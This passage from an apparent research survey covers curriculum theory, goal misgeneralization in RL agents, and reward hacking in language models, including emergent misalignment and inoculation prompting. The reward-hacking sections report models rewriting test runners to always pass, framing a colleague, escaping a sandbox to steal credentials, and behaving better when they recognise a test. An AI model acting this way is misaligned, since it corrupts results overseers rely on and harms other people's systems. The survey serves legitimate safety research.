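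### What theory says about self-chosen practice

Two papers from 2026 prove that a learner can save a great deal by choosing its own practice. The first, *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues), considers a learner that chooses from existing problems. A checker identifies the problems the learner gets wrong, and the learner asks an expert for worked solutions only to those. It trains a new model on its current mistakes, combines this model with the earlier ones, and repeats.

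Let ε be the learner's target error rate and D the logarithm of the number of models it could learn. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, the learner needs D/ε expert solutions if it doesn't choose which problems the expert solves, but only D × log(1/ε) if it does. For an error rate of 1%, that is 100D compared with about 4.6D. Choosing reduces only the number of expert solutions, and the learner still needs about as many problems.

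A similar result holds for reinforcement learning without an expert. Let C measure how rarely the starting model produces correct reasoning, so that C is about 1,000 if it does so once in 1,000 attempts. The number of answers the learner has to generate falls from

C × D/ε to C × D × log(1/ε) + D/ε.

When C is 1,000 and the error rate is 1%, the total falls from 100,000D to about 4,700D. A weak starting model still adds a lot to the total, but mostly at the beginning rather than with every later improvement in accuracy.

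The theorem favors practicing on failures, which worked poorly for Kumar and colleagues' robots. The difference arises because the theorem assumes some available model can solve every problem, which rules out cases like the ball that always rolls off the table. These simple versions of the results also assume that each model always gives the same answer to the same problem.

The second paper, *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* by Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026), lets the learner create its own problems by cutting long ones into shorter parts. The tasks are computations that apply the same rule at every step, such as keeping a running total on a 12-hour clock. As in a reverse curriculum, short tasks help because the learner almost never completes long ones at first. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, gets 10 steps right about 35% of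 the time, but 100 steps only about once in 38,000 attempts.

The paper proves that a learner can start from a model that can do only the short computations and combine them into progressively longer ones. In a version where the learner can ask for the correct result at any step, the number of results it needs grows more slowly than any fixed power of the computation's length, while training directly on every step requires a number of results proportional to that length.

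The proof relies on each result in these computations depending only on the previous result and the next input, which makes any section of a long computation a valid problem in its own right. Most hard mathematics problems can't be divided this way. SOAR's teacher had to find useful easier problems by trial and error, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that such a search will succeed.

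## Which unwanted habits carry over from practice to the match?

Suppose the office robot practices every evening with bins under the windows. It does well, but the next day it leaves most of the bins full. It may lack a skill that the match requires, like the SEAR program that limited its own reach. It may have the skills but pursue a goal that matched the reward only in practice, such as driving to the windows. Or it may have learned to exploit a flaw in the scoring, such as by waving its arm in front of the sensor that counts emptied bins.

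| Failure | Recorded reward in the match | Bins emptied | What the robot does when the bins move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing skill | Low | Few | Gets stuck or drops things |
| Wrong goal | Low | Few | Drives smoothly to the windows |
| Exploited scoring | High | Few | Triggers the sensor |

Comparing the recorded reward with an independent count of emptied bins shows whether an agent has exploited the scoring. *Countdown-Code*, a 2026 test environment for language models, allows a similar comparison. A model can either solve a mathematics problem or tamper with the tests that check its answer, and the environment records separately whether the tests pass and whether the answer is right.

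A wrong goal and a missing skill are hard to tell apart because the reward is low in both cases. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) proposed a statistical test that compares how likely the agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how likely it would be under an arbitrary policy. In a small grid, one agent went to the place where the goal used to be, and the test put the probability that it was pursuing a goal at over 99.9%. The probability was 7% for an agent that had memorized one route and got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation is impractical in large environments, so researchers there usually move the rewarded object and watch what the agent does instead.

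### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. The reward was correct during training, but the agent had always been able to earn it by moving right.

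The agent might have been looking for the wall instead. In a test with a permeable wall, however, the agent went straight through all 114 times it got there. But the critic, which estimates returns, gave its highest values just before the wall. The critic and the part of the agent that chose actions had therefore learned different wrong goals.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicates the original failure and reports that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to learn to find it anywhere. But a little variety isn't always enough. In a maze where a mouse looks for cheese, Langosco and colleagues' agent kept relying on the cheese's usual corner until the cheese's position had varied over quite a large area.

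In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured what share of training levels must distinguish the right goal from the wrong one for agents to learn the right one. With randomly chosen levels, the share was about 10% in two of their maze games and about 1% in the third.

A wrong goal that fails on only a few training levels has little effect on the average reward. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and an agent pursuing the wrong goal earns nothing on 1% of levels and the best possible return on the rest. Its average is then at most 0.01 below the best possible, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best average may leave the wrong goal in place.

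Choosing levels by regret avoids this averaging, because an agent that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from its usual corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if an agent's worst regret on any level is close to the lowest possible, its return is close to the best possible on every mix of those levels. In their experiments, the strongest method worked even when only 0.001% of the original levels distinguished the two goals, but it needed the exact regret. With estimated regret, the same method did worse than choosing levels at random in a game where the agent collects keys to open chests. Rutherford and colleagues found similar problems with regret estimates in robot navigation.

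Success rates on moved coins can also be misleading, because an agent may run into a coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The standard agent's small lead could come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava. An agent using the paper's own method keeps learning in the test levels without any reward, and it turned back for a coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck.

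### Do habits survive further training?

The CoinRun agent was not trained with the moved coin. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that even an agent that goes on to train on the match often keeps part of its old goal.

Brown and Young trained agents for 3 million steps to reach one object in a maze, such as a red cross, then trained most of them for another 3 million to reach a second object. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and counted how often it reached each one first. Across 108 agents, features of the first goal still attracted agents after the second round of training, even when the second goal lacked those features.

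If both goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and weakened learning about the new one. For example, an agent trained to look for red crosses and then black crosses would learn less about black than if the first goal had not been a cross. The order of the two stages could therefore change an agent's final preferences considerably. These preferences appeared in mazes unlike those in training, so they don't show that the first goal lowered the agent's reward on the second.

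Different shaped rewards may leave agents with different habits even when the underlying task is the same. In *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings*, Powell, Yu and Tokekar (2026) studied this indirectly in Overcooked. Their agents had to cook with unfamiliar partners who had the same sparse reward for deliveries but different shaped rewards. Six weights set the shaped rewards for behavior such as putting an ingredient in a pot or standing near the dish dispenser.

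The study compared teams of ten agents that chose each action by vote. In one kind of team, all ten agents had trained with the same shaped reward, while in the others each agent had trained with a different one. The table shows the average sparse reward with the unfamiliar partners.

| Kitchen layout | One agent | Ten, same shaped reward | Ten, random shaped rewards | Ten, evenly spread shaped rewards |
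|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random3 | 20.6 | 67.4 | 85.6 | 131.4 |
| Random0_Medium | 15.0 | 36.2 | 49.3 | 58.7 |
| Unident_S | 22.5 | 35.8 | 54.2 | 69.7 |

Voting accounts for much of the gain over a single agent, but varied shaped rewards increase it further. One possible reason is that shaped rewards give agents different ways of working, which would better prepare the team for an unfamiliar partner. But some of the new rewards may simply have trained more skilled agents than the standard one did. Powell and colleagues did not measure habits directly, such as where each agent waits or who fetches the dishes. A clearer test would pair agents trained with the same shaped reward but different random seeds, then pair agents trained with different shaped rewards, and compare the scores.

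### Does learned cheating spread?

A language model that learns to exploit the scoring on practice problems might also behave badly in unrelated situations. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broadly harmful behavior that results from training on a narrow bad behavior.

In *School of Reward Hacks* (August 2025), Taylor and colleagues trained models to imitate conversations where an assistant cheats on toy tasks. Yudelson and Ivanov report in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that the cheating spread to new and more realistic tasks, and that some but not all of the models became misaligned in other ways. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues reproduced the misalignment with GPT-4.1. Training on similar examples without the cheating did not cause it, so the cheating itself seems to matter. A follow-up from December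 2025, *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, reports that training on mild cheating also increased cheating on tasks where it would do serious harm, and that the increase was larger in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini.

These models imitated cheating that someone else had written. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model has to carry out the cheat itself and earn a reward for it. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They told a model about particular loopholes, in its prompt or through synthetic documents added to its training data, and then trained it on Anthropic's own coding tasks, which contained those loopholes. Yudelson and Ivanov describe the resulting misalignment as strong and consistent across all the tests, which included sabotage and cooperation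 with malicious users.

Anthropic's model and tasks are private, so other researchers had to rebuild the experiment. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) used open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. Most of the models learned to cheat, but the misalignment was much less consistent. The average misalignment rate across six tests was 4.0–6.4% in the four most misaligned runs where the prompt described the loopholes, and 5.7–12.8% in the four runs where models learned to cheat after training on synthetic documents.

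Much of this came from one test, in which a trading assistant can expand its own role by framing a human colleague for breaking the rules. One model did this 65% of the time, but its rates on two sets of direct questions were only 2.5% and 5.5%. Averaging such different tests gives a poor picture of how far the cheating spread.

Yudelson and Ivanov found that learning to cheat on coding tasks led to almost no other misaligned behavior. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a varied set of these tasks without telling them about any loopholes. Both models learned to cheat. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and it replaced the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success. Both models showed almost no misalignment on Anthropic's six misalignment tests, except that Kimi sometimes failed one of them, as it had before training.

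Both models can become misaligned, as they did after imitating insecure code. Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that the synthetic documents in earlier studies taught models to see cheating as a single trait, possibly one that belongs to a malicious character. Another possibility is that varied loopholes teach separate tricks. They also acknowledge that their training may have been too weak.

But cheating can spread without synthetic documents. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used only hints in the prompt when they trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The model's misalignment rose as it learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to.

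Whether cheating spreads to new loopholes depends on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that after training on some loopholes, Qwen models exploited others more often only when explicitly asked to, while GPT-OSS models did so whether or not they were asked. *Countdown-Code* also finds that learned cheating carries over to unfamiliar kinds of task.

Tests without a visible score may miss some unwanted habits. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Anthropic model on 80 production environments that they knew it could cheat on. In simulated security tests, the trained model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organizations' systems to get an answer key. Before this training, the model never made unauthorized attacks. But the trained model appeared aligned when there was no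 clear grader, and the researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research.

OpenAI calls this pattern reward-seeking, where a model adjusts its behavior to what it believes its grader rewards. Reward-seeking may explain part of the disagreement, because Yudelson and Ivanov's models also sought rewards more often after training, mainly when it was fairly obvious how to earn them. It doesn't explain why MacDiarmid and colleagues found misalignment more broadly.

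The most direct remedy is to fix the scoring, but Anthropic reported in September 2026 that this kind of cheating gets harder to reduce as models advance. Trainers have therefore also looked for ways to keep it from spreading when they fail to prevent it.

### Labeling the practice

Rajendran and colleagues labeled practice with an extra input to the agent's network. If a Q-learner used a table instead, this label would keep both bad habits and useful skills from reaching the match, because practice would change only the entries marked "practice". A neural network uses many of the same weights for practice and the match, so some of what it learns will usually carry over.

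A label can still sharply separate two policies in a network. Tan and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code whose requests contained an unusual string of characters, and 6,000 examples of secure code without it. The model then gave misaligned answers when the string was present and aligned ones when it wasn't.

Inoculation prompting, which two research groups introduced in October 2025, labels the training examples with a prompt that asks for the unwanted behavior. After training, the trainer removes the prompt, and the model shows the behavior less than it would after ordinary training on the same examples. In one of Tan and colleagues' experiments, all the training answers were in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained with the prompt "You always speak in Spanish" later answered in English but still often used capitals.

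A simplified model with two numbers illustrates why the meaning of the label matters. Let u be the general tendency toward a bad behavior and v the effect of the label. The probability of the behavior is σ(u + v) in practice and σ(u) in the match, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). Each training step that makes the behavior more likely in practice raises u and v by the same amount. Suppose u starts at −3, and training continues until the behavior has a 95% probability in practice.

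| Label during practice | Probability in practice before training | Probability in the match after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 95% |
| A meaningless tag (v starts at 0) | 5% | 50% |
| A request that already works (v starts at 6) | 95% | 5% |

When the request already produces the behavior, training has nothing left to change, so the general tendency stays low. Tan and colleagues similarly argue that the request makes the examples less surprising to the model. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found supporting evidence in a second paper, *Inoculation Prompting*. In four comparisons, prompts that produced more of the bad behavior before training tended to prevent it better afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. Meaningless labels helped less than the simplified model predicts, and one that Tan and colleagues tested gave no protection.

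The benefits can be large. Wichers and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model entirely on code that cheated by hard-coding the expected answer. With two of their four prompts, the model wrote more correct solutions after training than before, probably because the examples still taught it to follow instructions and write valid code. Tan and colleagues used one prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", with three training datasets, including the one from *School of Reward Hacks*. The prompt greatly reduced the broad misalignment from all three, but the models still learned the narrow behavior in each dataset, such as writing insecure code.

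Jose and Stastny got a similar result with reinforcement learning. When the training prompt described cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but it ended up about as aligned as models that had never learned to. Golechha and colleagues found no such benefit in a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, and misalignment was highest with inoculation prompts in two of their tests. This is weak evidence against the method, because they ran each prompt only once and there was little misalignment to prevent.

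Teaching the model beforehand that cheating was acceptable did not protect it from misalignment as the prompt did. Jose and Stastny trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as compatible with good behavior. It then spoke favorably of cheating and defended that view in debates. Yet after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were 0.37–0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25–0.36 across five runs without the documents. The documents had caused some misalignment on their own, mostly on one test, but the difference remained when the researchers left that test out.

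### When the label fails, and what else it blocks

Inoculation makes a behavior less common by default but doesn't remove it. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), training prompts told the model it was in an environment named by an invented word. The table shows the model's later misalignment scores with different prompts, first on the study's in-distribution test and then on its out-of-distribution test.

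| Prompt | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Sandbox | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Simulation | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Quarantine | 0.51 | 0.37 |

The behavior often returned even when a prompt said the network was not in the special environment. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) may explain why. It found that the behavior returned more strongly when a prompt put the network into an internal state similar to its state during training. This similarity predicted the behavior's return better than shared wording or meaning did, though the evidence is only a correlation.

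Telling a model that it is being tested can also hide a habit. Golechha and colleagues added phrases to the prompts of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model that had learned to cheat. Phrases about being evaluated reduced its misalignment more than instructions to behave well did. The samples were small, but if the effect is real, a test that is recognizable as one will underestimate how much of a habit has carried over. Prompts that described a sandbox or simulation increased misalignment, probably because the model had learned its bad behavior under similar descriptions.

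Small changes in wording can make inoculation fail. To prevent a model from agreeing with users' wrong answers, Wichers and colleagues told it during training to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct. Changing "behave" to "respond" made the prompt much less effective. Inoculation may also fail if the model would refuse the request, because the prompt then doesn't account for the behavior being trained. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that models often didn't produce harmful behavior when prompted to, possibly because they refused. Asking a model to play a "villainous and wicked advisor" worked better.

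Labels can also block useful transfer. In the simplified model, a useful behavior that the prompt doesn't mention becomes 95% likely in practice but only 50% likely in the match, the same as a behavior with a meaningless tag. Similarly, when Tan and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against Spanish, the model also learned less about writing in capitals. This didn't happen with a smaller Qwen model.

Other measured drawbacks have been modest. Most of the prompts Wichers and colleagues used against excessive agreement slightly lowered accuracy on the mathematics task used in training. When they added inoculation prompts to clean data, which contained no unwanted behavior to inoculate against, they found no significant loss on the main tasks, but a model trained this way on clean Reddit data became worse at following instructions.

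One way to limit the drawbacks of inoculation is to use the inoculation prompt only on examples that contain the unwanted behavior. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) does this and gives the clean examples other prompts, including some with the opposite meaning. The model can then learn useful behavior without the inoculation prompt, and fewer prompts bring back the bad behavior. But the trainer has to know which examples are clean. In reinforcement learning, that means detecting the cheating while the model is still learning it, and a trainer who could do that reliably could withhold the reward instead.
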